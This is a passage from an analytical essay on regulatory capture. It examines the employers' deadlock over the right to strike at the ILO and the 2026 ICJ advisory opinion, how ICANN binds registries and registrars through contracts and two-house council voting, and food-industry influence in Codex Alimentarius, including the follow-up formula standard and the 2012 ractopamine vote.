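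The workers did less well on the practice of states. Later practice can carry the same authority as a treaty's text only if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A large majority of states accepted the supervisors' reading, but several had objected to it over the years, and four that took part in the case (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed it. The judges therefore found no such agreement.

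The judges instead based their finding of a "common understanding" on two human rights treaties from 1966. The covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike, while the covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, which its supervisory committee reads as including strikes. Only four parties to Convention 87 belong to neither covenant: the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia. The judges took the conduct of the first three and the silence of Saint Lucia as signs that all four shared the majority's view.

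This is the weakest step in the opinion. A state can accept a right to strike under one treaty and deny that another treaty contains it, as Switzerland and Costa Rica did in this case. The explicit clause in the 1966 covenant might suggest that drafters named the right to strike when they wanted to protect it. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agrees with the outcome but doubts the Court's treatment of treaty interpretation and state consent.

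Finally, the judges checked their answer against secondary evidence. They called the drafting history inconclusive because nearly all the governments consulted in 1948 had answered a question about public officials only. That reading is defensible, but it is generous to the workers because the ILO's staff had summed up the replies so broadly. The judges gave more weight to most parties' acceptance of the right and to regional human rights treaties in Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas. They also said they could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies but were free to disagree with them.

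The result, on 21 May 2026, was ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike.

Judge Peter Tomka, dissenting, thought that the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed. In his view, the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal running of organisations, but no particular form of economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Judges Abraham and Hmoud also voted against the opinion. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World Unite and Strike* notes that several judges, including Tomka, did not accept that the drafting history was inconclusive.

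### What the Court left undecided

The judges did not decide who may strike, over what, or after how much notice. They stated in the opinion that they were not determining the "content, scope or conditions" of the right.

The judges did not rule on the experts' authority either. The workers' original request also asked whether the experts were competent to derive a right to strike from the convention and to specify its limits. The resolution that the Governing Body voted on left this question out, and the judges refused to restore it. In *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, Vogt, a lawyer who works with unions, takes the phrase "great weight" as affirming the experts' competence to interpret. Vogt is right that the phrase will help unions in other courts. But a court can find a committee's opinion persuasive without deciding that the committee may issue authoritative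 interpretations, and the employers had challenged the experts' authority.

### Deadlock or capture?

Some of the evidence points to capture. The employers' intention is clear because they announced it, and for more than a decade they kept the ILO's most prominent supervisory forum from drawing conclusions about strikes. Carpenter and Moss describe keeping a rule on the books while stopping its application as corrosive capture.

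However, a body has been captured only if it has departed from its public purpose, and here the two sides disputed what that purpose was. The employers had a stronger case than Novitz and Hendy suggest when they write that the only surprise about the ruling was that it was not unanimous. The convention does not mention a right to strike, the drafting record gave the employers some support, and four of the 14 judges reached the same conclusion as they did. The disagreement was legitimate, but the employers turned it into a deadlock by withholding their cooperation, and the deadlock suited them better than it suited the workers.

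The employers could not make the breakdown permanent, because a majority of the Governing Body could send the question to judges whom the employers had no power to block. But that majority did not form until 11 years after the breakdown, and most of the delay depended on governments, which held half the votes throughout.

The harm the delay did to workers is hard to measure. According to the ITUC's own index, which Wolters Kluwer cites, 131 countries restricted or banned strikes in 2025. That was 87 per cent of those surveyed, the highest level since the index began. Some of these countries never ratified the convention, and others might have ignored the standards committee even if it had been at full strength.

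### Since the opinion

Advisory opinions are not formally binding, so the effect of this one depends largely on how the ILO's members respond. The ITUC expects supervision of Convention 87 to resume in full, including on strikes, according to STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026). After the 2023 vote, the employers said they would keep pressing for a negotiated standard whatever the Court decided.

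There was no repeat of 2012 at the Conference in June 2026. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* reports that the standards committee met and held a special sitting on Belarus, where dozens of union leaders are in prison. This does not yet prove that employers will let the committee draw conclusions about strikes, because it met normally for years without drawing any. In July, Wolters Kluwer wrote that either renewed cooperation or further conflict was possible.

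Employers who still want to keep strikes out of those conclusions will need a narrower argument. They can no longer plausibly claim that it is unsettled whether the right exists, but they can say that the experts have gone too far in defining its limits. If the experts criticise a country for banning strikes in schools or hospitals, for example, employers can reply that the Court did not say whether teachers or nurses may strike, or whether the experts may decide that.

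## How does ICANN bind the companies that help write its rules?

ICANN binds companies directly, through contracts. The companies that run or sell domain names agree to follow future policies, and their own representatives vote on those policies. They sign because ICANN controls something they need to do business. A labour convention, by contrast, binds a company only if its government ratifies the text and passes a law.

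### Control of the root

The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another on the internet. A registry keeps the database of all names with a particular ending, such as .com or .org. Registrars sell the names to the public and have the registry record each sale. The root zone, a file at the top of the system, lists every valid ending and the computers that answer queries about it. If an ending is missing from that file, names under it do not work for ordinary users.

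A registry therefore depends on its entry in the root, and whoever decides on the entries can demand a contract in return. The contract can also require the registry to deal only with registrars that have signed their own contract, which brings those sellers under the same rules. ICANN calls registries and registrars its "contracted parties".

ICANN can bind these companies only through its contracts with them. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) state that it has no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority", so it cannot prosecute a registrar, although it can enforce the registrar's contract.

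### How the United States gave up control

The US government funded the research network that grew into the internet. It did not formally assert control over the contents of the root zone file until 1998, according to Milton Mueller, a public policy scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Federal agencies then made a branch of the Commerce Department responsible for contracting out the work.

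In the same year the Commerce Department published a White Paper, followed by a proposal to pass control to a new non-profit corporation with an international board. One organiser of the founding meetings recalled in CircleID, an online publication for the internet industry, that most people were shocked because governments don't usually give up power. The law professor Tamar Frankel, who chaired the first meeting, divided the participants into small groups that mixed engineers, businesses and noncommercial users. Each group could report back only what its members had agreed on, and every group found something to report despite years of fighting over domain names.

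Under ICANN's multistakeholder model, companies, technical experts, civil society, users and governments share decisions, and governments do not have the final word by default. ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which renewed it periodically with minor changes until the Obama administration let it lapse on 1 October 2016.

In *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, the legal scholar Raustiala (2023) finds the 1998 decision easy to explain and the 2016 decision much harder. States often delegate tasks to international organisations for their expertise, or because a promise is more credible when somebody else carries it out. The usual theory treats the state as a principal and the organisation as its agent. The agent may have wide discretion, but the principal can always change the terms or take the power back. The 1998 arrangement fits this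 theory. In 2016, however, the United States gave up its authority for good, which Raustiala calls abdication.

Raustiala argues that the United States wanted to keep other governments out. From the 2000s, a growing number of states, often led by authoritarian ones, pressed to move control of the internet to multilateral bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The root was safer with a body that limited governments' role by design than with one in which they voted. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *What's Next for ICANN in the Absence of U.S. Oversight*, Raustiala adds that Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance strengthened the campaign for multilateral control and encouraged the administration to move faster.

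Mueller rejects the claim that American oversight protected freedom on the internet, and writes that the Commerce Department explicitly refused to include protections for freedom of expression. The US government could still have worried about what other governments would do with the contract, even if it neglected free expression while it held the contract itself.

"Abdication" may nevertheless be a little too strong. ICANN is still a California corporation with its principal office in Los Angeles County, and American courts kept their jurisdiction over it when the United States gave up its contract. Raustiala thinks a move out of California is unlikely but possible.

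Companies got votes at ICANN for a different reason than at the ILO. The ILO's founders could not compel anyone and wanted employers to cooperate. The United States could already compel registries, and it handed that power to a private body partly to keep rival states from taking it over.

### From a proposal to a contractual duty

Policy for generic domain endings, those such as .com that do not belong to a country, goes through a council with two houses. The contracted parties sit in one house and everyone else sits in the other. ICANN's Nominating Committee, which also chooses half of the board, appoints one voting member to each house.

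| | Contracted parties house | Non-contracted parties house |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 for registries, 3 for registrars, 1 appointee | 6 for commercial users, 6 for noncommercial users, 1 appointee |
| Total votes | 7 | 13 |
| Simple majority | 4 | 7 |
| Two thirds | 5 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 6 | 10 |

Suppose someone wants registrars to phone every buyer of a domain name to check the buyer's contact details. ICANN's bylaws allow policies on the accuracy of registration data, so the proposal can proceed as follows.

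1. ICANN's board, the council or one of ICANN's advisory committees asks for a report on the issue. Within the council, a majority of one house is enough.
2. The council opens a policy development process. This takes more than a third of each house or more than two thirds of one house, so nine members of the non-contracted house can do it without a single vote from the industry.
3. The council approves a charter for a team, by the same thresholds, and the team drafts recommendations.
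4. The council votes on the recommendations. Many contracts treat a two-thirds vote of the council as proof of consensus, and under those contracts a new obligation needs what the bylaws call a supermajority.
5. The board publishes the proposal at least 21 days before acting, takes comments and votes. A decision on such a policy needs a majority of all 16 directors, and the board must publish its reasons. It can reject a recommendation that had a supermajority only by a vote of more than two thirds.
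6. The policy becomes a duty under the existing contracts. A registrar that opposed the telephone check, or never heard of it, has to start making calls.

A supermajority requires two thirds of each house, or three quarters of one and a simple majority of the other. Either way, it needs at least four of the seven votes in the contracted house. Registries and registrars hold six of those seven votes, so a new obligation fails if four of their representatives refuse to support it.

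The industry as a whole can thus veto the policies that bind it without outside help. Employers at the ILO, by contrast, need about a sixth of the governments to help them block a convention. Registries and registrars are closer to the position of shipowners under the Maritime Labour Convention.

However, neither half of the industry has a veto alone. If all three registry representatives vote no, the three registrars and the appointee still have four votes, enough to pass the policy if it also gets ten votes from the other house. Registries must then obey a rule that all their representatives opposed. This could well happen, because the two groups do different work and a rule may cost registries money without costing registrars anything.

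The noncommercial users have as many seats as the industry but less power. If all six noncommercial members oppose a policy, the six commercial members and the appointee still form a majority of seven in the house they share, and the policy passes if it also gets six votes from the contracted companies.

A single company has much less power than the industry does. No company, counting its subsidiaries and affiliates, may have more than one employee, officer or director on the council at a time. Members normally serve no more than two consecutive two-year terms. A large registrar that dislikes the telephone check cannot stop it without persuading competitors, some of which may already check their customers and would want other registrars to bear the same cost.

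The early stages matter for judging whether the industry has captured the process. Registries and registrars cannot keep a threatening proposal off the agenda, because the other house can open the process without them. They also cannot shut down a process just because they dislike it, since that requires a supermajority and "significant cause". They can refuse their consent at the end, but only in public and after a team has spent months or years on the text.

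### Subjects beyond the council's reach

The veto applies only to subjects that are open to policy. The bylaws' list of these subjects for registries and registrars includes the stability of the system, the allocation of names, access to registration data, common ownership of registries and registrars, and arrangements for the customers of a registrar that goes out of business. It also includes disputes over who may register a name, "as opposed to the use" of the name. If two firms both claim the name of a shoe brand, ICANN's policies can provide a way to settle the dispute, but ICANN has no say over the quality of the shoes the winner sells on the site, because its bylaws forbid it to regulate the content of websites.

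Neither list mentions prices, and ICANN's standard registry contract expressly prevents council policies from setting them. Each registry's contract with ICANN therefore governs what it may charge. The council does not vote on these agreements, which the bylaws confirm ICANN may negotiate and enforce. They can include "public interest commitments", promises that go beyond the standard terms.

As a result, users can vote on how registrars record their domain names but not on what registries charge for them. There is a reasonable case for this, since competing firms that voted together on prices would attract antitrust scrutiny, and a council of interested parties is a poor way to find the right price. But the annual fee may matter more to a domain name's owner than anything the council decides.

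Nobody can challenge the terms of agreements that were in force on 1 October 2016 on the ground that they exceed ICANN's mission. This protection also covers renewals of those agreements, and later agreements that do not differ materially from the standard form of that date. Without it, a registry might have argued that the new limits on ICANN's mission cancelled inconvenient promises the registry had already made. The protection also prevents users who think one of these contracts goes too far from arguing that it exceeds ICANN's mission.

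### The board and the governments

The board has 16 voting directors. The Nominating Committee picks eight of them. The bodies for internet addresses, country endings such as .fr, and generic names pick two each, and the organisations of individual users pick one. ICANN's president holds the last seat. The contracted house chooses one of the two generic-names directors by a 60 per cent vote of its members. This requires five of its seven votes, so the companies can fill the seat without the appointee's agreement.

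The companies directly choose one of ICANN's 16 directors, who must act in ICANN's interests and not as their representative. The companies' contracted house cannot remove that director alone, because removal also needs the support of three quarters of the whole council.

ICANN bars government officials from serving as directors, but not people who work for registries or registrars. Those who do serve must disclose their business interests every year and may not vote on a matter in which they have a material and direct financial interest. In most international organisations, government officials vote and company employees can only observe.

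Any national government may join ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. The board must take the committee's advice into account and explain any decision not to follow it. If the committee adopts advice without any formal objection, the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60 per cent. The two must then look for a solution, but if they find none, the board's decision stands.

The 60 per cent rule protects governments' advice less than it seems to. Ten directors must vote to reject advice that governments agree on by consensus, only one more than the nine, a majority of all directors, needed for an ordinary policy decision. Any formal objection prevents consensus, so a single government can deny this protection to advice that all the others support.

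Governments' advice has carried more weight in decisions on new domain endings. CircleID's *Bringing a Responsible Closure to the gTLD Implement Process* (2011) quotes a rule that ICANN added to its guidebook for applicants. Under that rule, a thoroughly explained consensus objection from governments would create "a strong presumption" that the board should not approve the application. The article expresses doubt that even this would satisfy the governments.

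Some governments in Europe, Latin America and Asia have complained that the committee is ineffectual. Raustiala replied in the interview that the governments' lack of control is "a feature, not a bug", since no group is supposed to dominate. *The crucial and contested global public good*, an article in Internet Policy Review, also finds ICANN's model more transparent and accountable than an intergovernmental one. Companies could still have too much influence within the model. Limiting the role of governments removes one possible check on the industry, so other participants have to provide it.

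### Can users hold their own?

ICANN's bylaws list among its core values a reasonable balance between different interests, "while also avoiding capture". The two-house council is the main way ICANN pursues this, and it gives the industry organised opponents.

Those opponents include other businesses. The commercial users' group has separate constituencies for businesses in general, intellectual property owners and internet service providers. A trademark owner wants to get an infringing name back quickly and cheaply, while a registrar earns money from selling names and would rather not police them. The contracted parties and the commercial users together hold 12 of the council's 20 votes, but they are not a single bloc.

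Noncommercial users helped change ICANN's first policy of this kind, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which lets a trademark owner, without going to court, take a domain name from someone who registered it in bad faith. The noncommercial users' constituency approved its charter in 1999 and devoted its first policy resolution to opposing the draft. Its founder wrote in CircleID that the draft was badly unbalanced and could have put many small companies out of business. The board responded over the following months by adding protections for domain-name holders.

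This is a participant's recollection, and it predates the present rules. It is also better evidence against capture by trademark owners than against capture by registries, because the registries were not asking for a harsher policy. But it shows that a group with little money could win changes to a rule that well-funded companies wanted.

Money matters more in the daily work. The same writer recalls too many task forces, committees and working groups to count, and quotes a colleague on the hundreds of conference calls at all hours and the meetings all over the world. A registry can assign an employee to this work and treat the salary as a business expense, while a volunteer for a users' group has to fit it around a job. At the ILO, states must by default pay for the union delegate's trip, whereas ICANN's bylaws do not oblige it to fund travel for participants in generic-names policy, although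 it may choose to.

Raustiala concedes that participation is unequal and that differences in resources explain much of the inequality, but says ICANN does better than average because it spends some of its substantial revenues on helping participants from poorer countries. That help is valuable, but ICANN decides whether to give it, even though the participants are meant to act as a check on ICANN.

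### Independent review and the .africa case

Anyone directly harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review. A panel of three decides whether ICANN broke its bylaws or articles of incorporation. Each side picks one panellist, and those two pick the third. ICANN pays the panel's costs, but each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under the current bylaws, the panel's decision is binding, and a court can enforce it.

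Sophia Bekele, whose company DotConnectAfrica applied to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that winning such a review achieves very little. DotConnectAfrica won its review when the panel found that ICANN's board had violated the bylaws. The company then went to court, hoping to present what it regarded as evidence of misconduct by ICANN's staff. The court never tried those claims because the company's lawyers had argued during the review that it had no other forum, and a doctrine called judicial estoppel stopped it from later taking a different position.

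Bekele lists other claimants who won and got little. One company won a review over its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the applications still failed. The registrar Namecheap won on its claims about transparency, but the contracts it had challenged did not change. A dispute over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the company behind the claim had been legally dissolved since 2018.

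Bekele has an obvious interest in the matter, and the article does not present ICANN's side. Part of an answer is in the bylaws, under which a panel decides whether ICANN followed its rules and may not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own. Proof that the board mishandled an application does not establish that the applicant should have won. The natural remedy is then a proper decision, which may go against the applicant again.

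That answer is fair, but reviews are expensive and their remedies are limited. The bylaws allow a panel to declare that ICANN broke the rules and to recommend that it suspend a decision, but they list no power to award the claimant a domain or rewrite a contract. Bekele puts the legal cost of a review in the millions of dollars. Few users' groups could pay that for a declaration, though a company with a valuable domain ending at stake might. The bylaws do require ICANN to seek ways for non-profit claimants to take part. ICANN's constituent bodies have since approved amendments to the sections on review, according to a draft of the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025).

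Bekele also sees the cases as proof that the multistakeholder model can mask capture by corporations or states. The .africa case is poor evidence of capture by industry, because the claimant was a company and its opponent was the African Union. According to Bekele, the African Union acted through the Governmental Advisory Committee on ICANN's advice. If so, an intergovernmental body used its place in ICANN to defeat a private applicant. The other cases Bekele describes do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard either, since they do not show that policy shifted in favour of the registries and registrars.

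Bekele was answering Charles Mok, a member of ICANN's Nominating Committee, in a debate about what people who want to govern AI can learn from internet governance. Mok replied that the examples were no doubt true and that civil society's participation was not perfect, but that civil society had at least been included from the beginning.

### The Empowered Community

When the United States gave up its contract, ICANN's board needed a new overseer. The 2016 bylaws created an association called the Empowered Community. Its five members are the organisations for IP addresses, country-code domains and generic domains, and the committees for individual users and governments. The community formally appoints every director except the president. It can also remove individual directors or the whole board, and reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws. If ICANN ignores these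 rights, the community can sue.

Some bylaws are "fundamental", including those on ICANN's mission, independent review and the make-up of the board. Changing them requires approval from the community and three quarters of the directors. In July 2026 four of the community's five members, all except the governments' committee, approved changes to the rules for overseeing ICANN's technical work, as the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) records.

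The contracted parties can influence only one of the five members, the generic-names organisation. It needs a majority in both of its houses to support most actions, so they can keep it from joining a challenge to the board, but they cannot stop the other four members. A formal request that the board reconsider a decision needs three members in favour and no more than one against.

Governments have a full vote here, except when the community challenges a board decision that followed their consensus advice. In that case, their committee may speak but its vote does not count. Without this exception, governments could press the board into a decision and then help to protect it.

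The voting rules that give the industry its veto in the two-house council are not fundamental bylaws, so two thirds of the directors could change them unless the community rejected the change. The generic-names organisation could not reject it alone. This gives the industry some reason to use its veto sparingly. Employers at the ILO are more secure, because they and the workers can together block any amendment to its Constitution.

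Under ICANN's bylaws, a member that wants the community to demand reconsideration of a decision needs at least one other member to support its petition. Without that support, the petition lapses and ICANN does not have to hold a public forum on the question. The committee for individual users, the only member whose task is to speak for them, therefore cannot get even a formal discussion of such a request on its own.

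Another check, the Specific Reviews provided for in the bylaws, is weaker for now. In these reviews, teams of up to 21 people from across ICANN's constituent bodies examine its performance and may ask for internal documents. CADE's *ICANN opens consultation on bylaw changes affecting oversight of key internet functions* reports that ICANN consulted the public on temporary changes to its review obligations. On 3 May 2026 the board approved an amendment to pause and reset the reviews, according to a notice from the Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional registries for internet addresses. The pause is meant to be temporary, and volunteers who have sat through many reviews may welcome it. But until the reviews resume, outsiders have one fewer way to find out whether ICANN enforces its contracts.

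## How much influence do food companies have in Codex without a vote?

Food companies cannot vote in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, and they cannot veto its decisions as registries and registrars together can at ICANN. The Commission sets food standards, such as how much of a pesticide may remain on an apple, which cheese may be called cheddar and what a label must state. Industry associations attend its meetings as observers, and many governments include company employees in their delegations.

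The Commission aims both to protect consumers' health and to facilitate trade in food, and *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* notes that these aims can conflict. This makes it harder to argue that industry has captured the Commission, because a standard that opens markets for meat exporters may serve the trade aim even if it does nothing for health.

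### From proposal to standard

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) voted to create the Commission in 1961. The WHO followed in 1963, which Codex counts as its founding year. The Commission now has 189 members, including the European Union, and meets once a year. About 600 people from 119 countries and 46 observer organisations took part in the July 2026 session, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

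Codex does most of its work in committees. Some deal with one subject across all foods, such as labelling or additives, and others with a single product, such as milk. In a 2008 legal study, *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, Pereira observes that very little remains to discuss when a standard reaches the full Commission, because the committees have already dealt with the controversial points. A company that wants to change a standard therefore needs to be in the committee.

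A limit on a drug residue in beef, for example, would normally go through eight steps.

1. The Commission decides to start work, or approves a committee's decision to do so.
2. The secretariat collects the scientific data and consults the expert panels that FAO and the WHO run jointly. For milk products it consults the International Dairy Federation, which is also an observer.
3. Governments and interested international organisations comment on the proposed draft, including its likely effect on their economic interests.
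4. The committee considers the comments and may amend the text.
5. The Executive Committee, a small steering group, reviews the text, and the Commission adopts it as a draft standard.
6. Governments and organisations comment again.
7. The committee may amend the text again.
8. After another review by the Executive Committee, the Commission adopts the final standard.

The Commission can skip the second round of comments and amendments by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and it often does. In 2008 it adopted 19 standards that way and 18 by the full procedure.

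The Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure require members to make every effort to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and a majority of the votes cast is enough. A government that objects can delay a standard, sometimes for many years, but cannot veto it.

### The two ways in

Industry associations can apply for observer status, as can consumer groups and scientific societies. The Executive Committee advises on each application and the heads of FAO and the WHO decide. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Observers* lists 171 non-governmental organisations, 59 intergovernmental bodies and 16 UN organisations. Observers can give their views at every stage. The Commission maintains that it would have little authority without their contributions. This claim has some merit, because officials often know less than manufacturers about how a food is made.

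However, Pereira counted only nine consumer representatives among the 157 non-governmental observers at the time. To qualify, an organisation needed members in only three countries, which could all be in the same region.

Food companies can also take part through national delegations. Each member sends one representative, who may bring alternates and advisers, and each government decides whether these can include company employees. The United States took 13 governmental and 8 non-governmental advisers to the 2012 session, according to the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). An adviser may vote only when standing in for the representative.

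*Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* describes both routes and says food companies also lobby governments at home. It finds that governments regularly invite private-sector representatives onto their delegations as technical advisers.

Codex does not pay for delegations or observers to attend its meetings. A Codex trust fund helps poorer countries take part, but in its first 12 years it received only $18 million of the $40 million it sought. Pereira doubts that these countries need travel money most, since they often lack the scientific staff to argue a technical case. Pereira also raises the suspicion that rich countries might use the fund to get more industry representatives into poor countries' delegations.

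### How voluntary standards gained legal force

Codex standards are voluntary, and for three decades governments could ignore them without legal consequences. That changed in 1995, when two agreements of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) took effect. The SPS Agreement covers food safety measures that affect trade, and the TBT Agreement covers other technical rules, including many on labelling.

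Under the SPS Agreement, a government can base its food safety rule on the international standard, make the rule conform to that standard, or produce scientific evidence that it needs something stricter. If a rule fits none of these, another WTO member can challenge it, and a government that loses and refuses to change the rule may face trade sanctions. Only governments can bring such cases, so a food company has to persuade one to act on its behalf.

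Pereira argues that the agreements strip national regulators of their discretion. Scientists can estimate how likely a residue is to harm someone, but science cannot determine how much risk a society should accept, and people in different countries may reasonably disagree about that. If national regulators can no longer act on their citizens' views, those citizens need a say at Codex, which sets the standard.

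For example, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had set standards for these hormones after a secret ballot, and the WTO panels that first heard the case treated those standards as binding. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, rejected that reading and confirmed that a member may choose its own level of protection. But it required a "rational relationship" between the ban and an assessment of the risk, and Europe lost. The agreement also requires governments to avoid arbitrary differences in how strictly they treat comparable risks. Pereira concludes that these conditions together make stricter protection virtually impossible.

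"Virtually impossible" is too strong, at least for a large market. The EU has prohibited growth promoters and imports of meat from treated animals since 1996, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012), and the ban is still in force. The legal scholar Robert Howse, whom Pereira cites, reads the rulings more favourably. He thinks they oblige a government to investigate a risk and explain its choice, which should improve democratic debate about it.

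A small country that depends on food exports is less able to defy a WTO ruling. Often no dispute arises, because many countries copy Codex texts directly into national law. A company that gets a favourable sentence into a standard may therefore see it become law in dozens of countries.

### Who attends the committees

*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues) examined the labelling committee's work on front-of-pack nutrition labels, using its documents from 2016 to 2023. An earlier paper, *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), examined the committee that handles infant foods. It used the published reports of meetings between 2015 and 2019 to sort participants by the kind of organisation they worked for. Both studies also analysed the arguments that each side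 put forward.

| | Front-of-pack labels, 2016–2023 | Infant foods, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, share of observers | 84.2% | 70.8% |
| Civil society, share of observers | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Industry, share of national delegates | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Ministries other than health, share of national delegates | 59.8% | 37.2% |

On the infant-food committee, an average of 63 national delegates a year came from the food industry and between two and three from civil society groups. The industry figure is probably too low, because some delegates' employers aren't listed. At one session, Vietnam listed 11 delegates without saying where they worked. An internet search identified five of them as industry employees, bringing the industry total to 12 of the delegation's 21 members.

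The WHO's department for maternal and child health funded the infant-food study, and Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the labelling study as part of wider work on ultra-processed foods. Neither funder is neutral about these products, but anyone can check the counts against the published lists.

The pattern is similar over a longer period. Of the 37 members that attended at least nine of the infant-food committee's 11 sessions from 2009 to 2019, 30 brought people from companies or business associations. On average, these people made up 73 per cent of the French delegation and 68 per cent of the German one. Nestlé had employees on the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations. It was also represented among the observers through International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), which represents formula makers. Nestlé belonged to all 22 of ISDI's member associations.

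Even so, private interests accounted for 42 per cent of attendees in those years, delegates and observers combined. Most attendees worked for governments or other public bodies. The figures show that industry had far better access than its critics, but one has to read the texts to find out how it used that access.

### What formula makers won and lost

In 2010, New Zealand proposed revising the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children older than six months. The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted the new text in November 2023, according to its publication *The fire must start within the countries*. Boatwright and colleagues followed the three issues on which delegates disagreed most.

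One was cross-promotion, the use of similar names and packaging so that advertising for one product also sells another. This helps companies where the law restricts advertising for infant formula but not for milk aimed at toddlers. The committee considered a ban that explicitly used the term "cross-promotion". The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term and that it could create unnecessary barriers to trade, and ISDI called the proposed wording subjective. In 2019 Australia offered alternative wording, and 11 delegations that had supported the ban agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise".

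The companies' victory was partial. The term disappeared, but the committee still prohibited cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers for products aimed at older infants. It is also unclear whether industry changed the 11 delegations' minds. Burkina Faso and Mali, which both gave way, had sent only ministry officials that year.

The industry was divided on protein. Dairy producers wanted a high maximum, while ISDI argued for a minimum of 1.65 grams per 100 kilocalories. The committee set the minimum at 1.8 grams and cut the maximum for older infants from 5.5 grams to 3.0, so neither got what it wanted. ISDI also wanted to replace a requirement for clinical evaluation of low-protein products with the looser phrase "scientifically substantiated". The committee kept clinical evaluation and gave the task to national or regional authorities.

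The third dispute concerned sugar. Several exporting countries and an industry group wanted to allow 14 grams of carbohydrate per 100 kilocalories in the product for young children. They cited an expert report that had received funding from Nestlé, Danone and other formula makers. The committee chose 12.5 grams, prohibited added sucrose and fructose, and capped carbohydrates other than lactose at 2.5 grams. It was more lenient on the product for older infants, which may contain some sucrose or fructose "if needed".

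Boatwright and colleagues conclude that rich countries and industry groups dominated the procedure. They did dominate attendance, but companies lost several decisions they cared about despite having about 26 delegates for every one from civil society, which is hard to reconcile with capture in the strong sense. A few health groups, chiefly Helen Keller International and the International Baby Food Action Network, seem to have been effective with few delegates. They spoke as observers and helped poorer countries prepare their positions, and the delegations of Nepal, Cambodia, Laos and Tanzania included people from civil society. The researchers warn that this work depends on donations and could end without them.

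A less reassuring reading of the result is that manufacturers of follow-up and toddler milks may benefit more from having an international standard at all than from permission to add more sugar. The WHO has long held that these milks are unnecessary, and the standard treats them as an ordinary traded food.

### The scientific panels

Codex debates about additives, pesticide residues and veterinary drugs start from the findings of an expert panel. FAO and the WHO convene the panels, whose members serve as independent specialists, and neither governments nor companies have seats. The best known is the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which also assesses drug residues in meat. Codex calls the panels' work risk assessment and keeps it separate from risk management, in which governments decide how to respond.

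Experts must declare any interest that could create a real, potential or apparent conflict. Their reports should state the uncertainties and record minority opinions. Pereira regards their assessment as the critical moment of the procedure because it heavily influences everything that follows. A company cannot override that assessment by sending more people to the next meeting.

The protection has gaps. Qualified experts who have had no contact with industry are very difficult to find, and Pereira wants FAO and the WHO to disclose the details in each case. Pereira also thinks they should pay the experts a fee as well as their expenses, so that the experts rely less on industry. Funding the panels is also a problem. In 2012 the United States and the EU jointly raised the possibility of using non-government sources, according to the USDA. Any such funding would have had to comply with FAO and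 WHO rules on independence, but a panel that needs its next grant from food companies would be a weaker safeguard.

### Ractopamine, 69 to 67

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. The expert committee assessed it several times and judged certain residue levels safe. The resulting limits had reached the last of the eight steps by 2010, but governments could not agree to adopt them. A year later the Office of the US Trade Representative complained that political considerations were clouding the decisions of a food safety authority.

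In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The USDA reports that members voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained. If one supporter had voted the other way, the vote would have tied at 68 and the limits would have failed.

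Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the new limits a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada. Ractopamine was illegal in the EU and China. The new standard would probably make it easier for exporters to challenge such bans at the WTO, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012).

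The opposition had some scientific basis, although American officials described it as mainly non-scientific. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) cites the EU's food safety authority, which had found too little data to propose any limits and could not rule out a risk to human health. Two scientific bodies had reached different conclusions about whether the evidence was good enough. That left governments to decide how cautious to be, and they split almost evenly.

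A scientific panel supported the meat exporters' position, but they still waited two years and won by the narrowest possible margin. This looks more like a conflict between trading blocs than an industry controlling a regulator. But because the ballot was secret, nobody can check whether delegations with industry advisers voted differently from the others.

Neither side seemed happy with deciding such questions by vote. The Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that a majority of only two votes had settled the matter, and the United States, which had won, said that votes should remain a rare exception.

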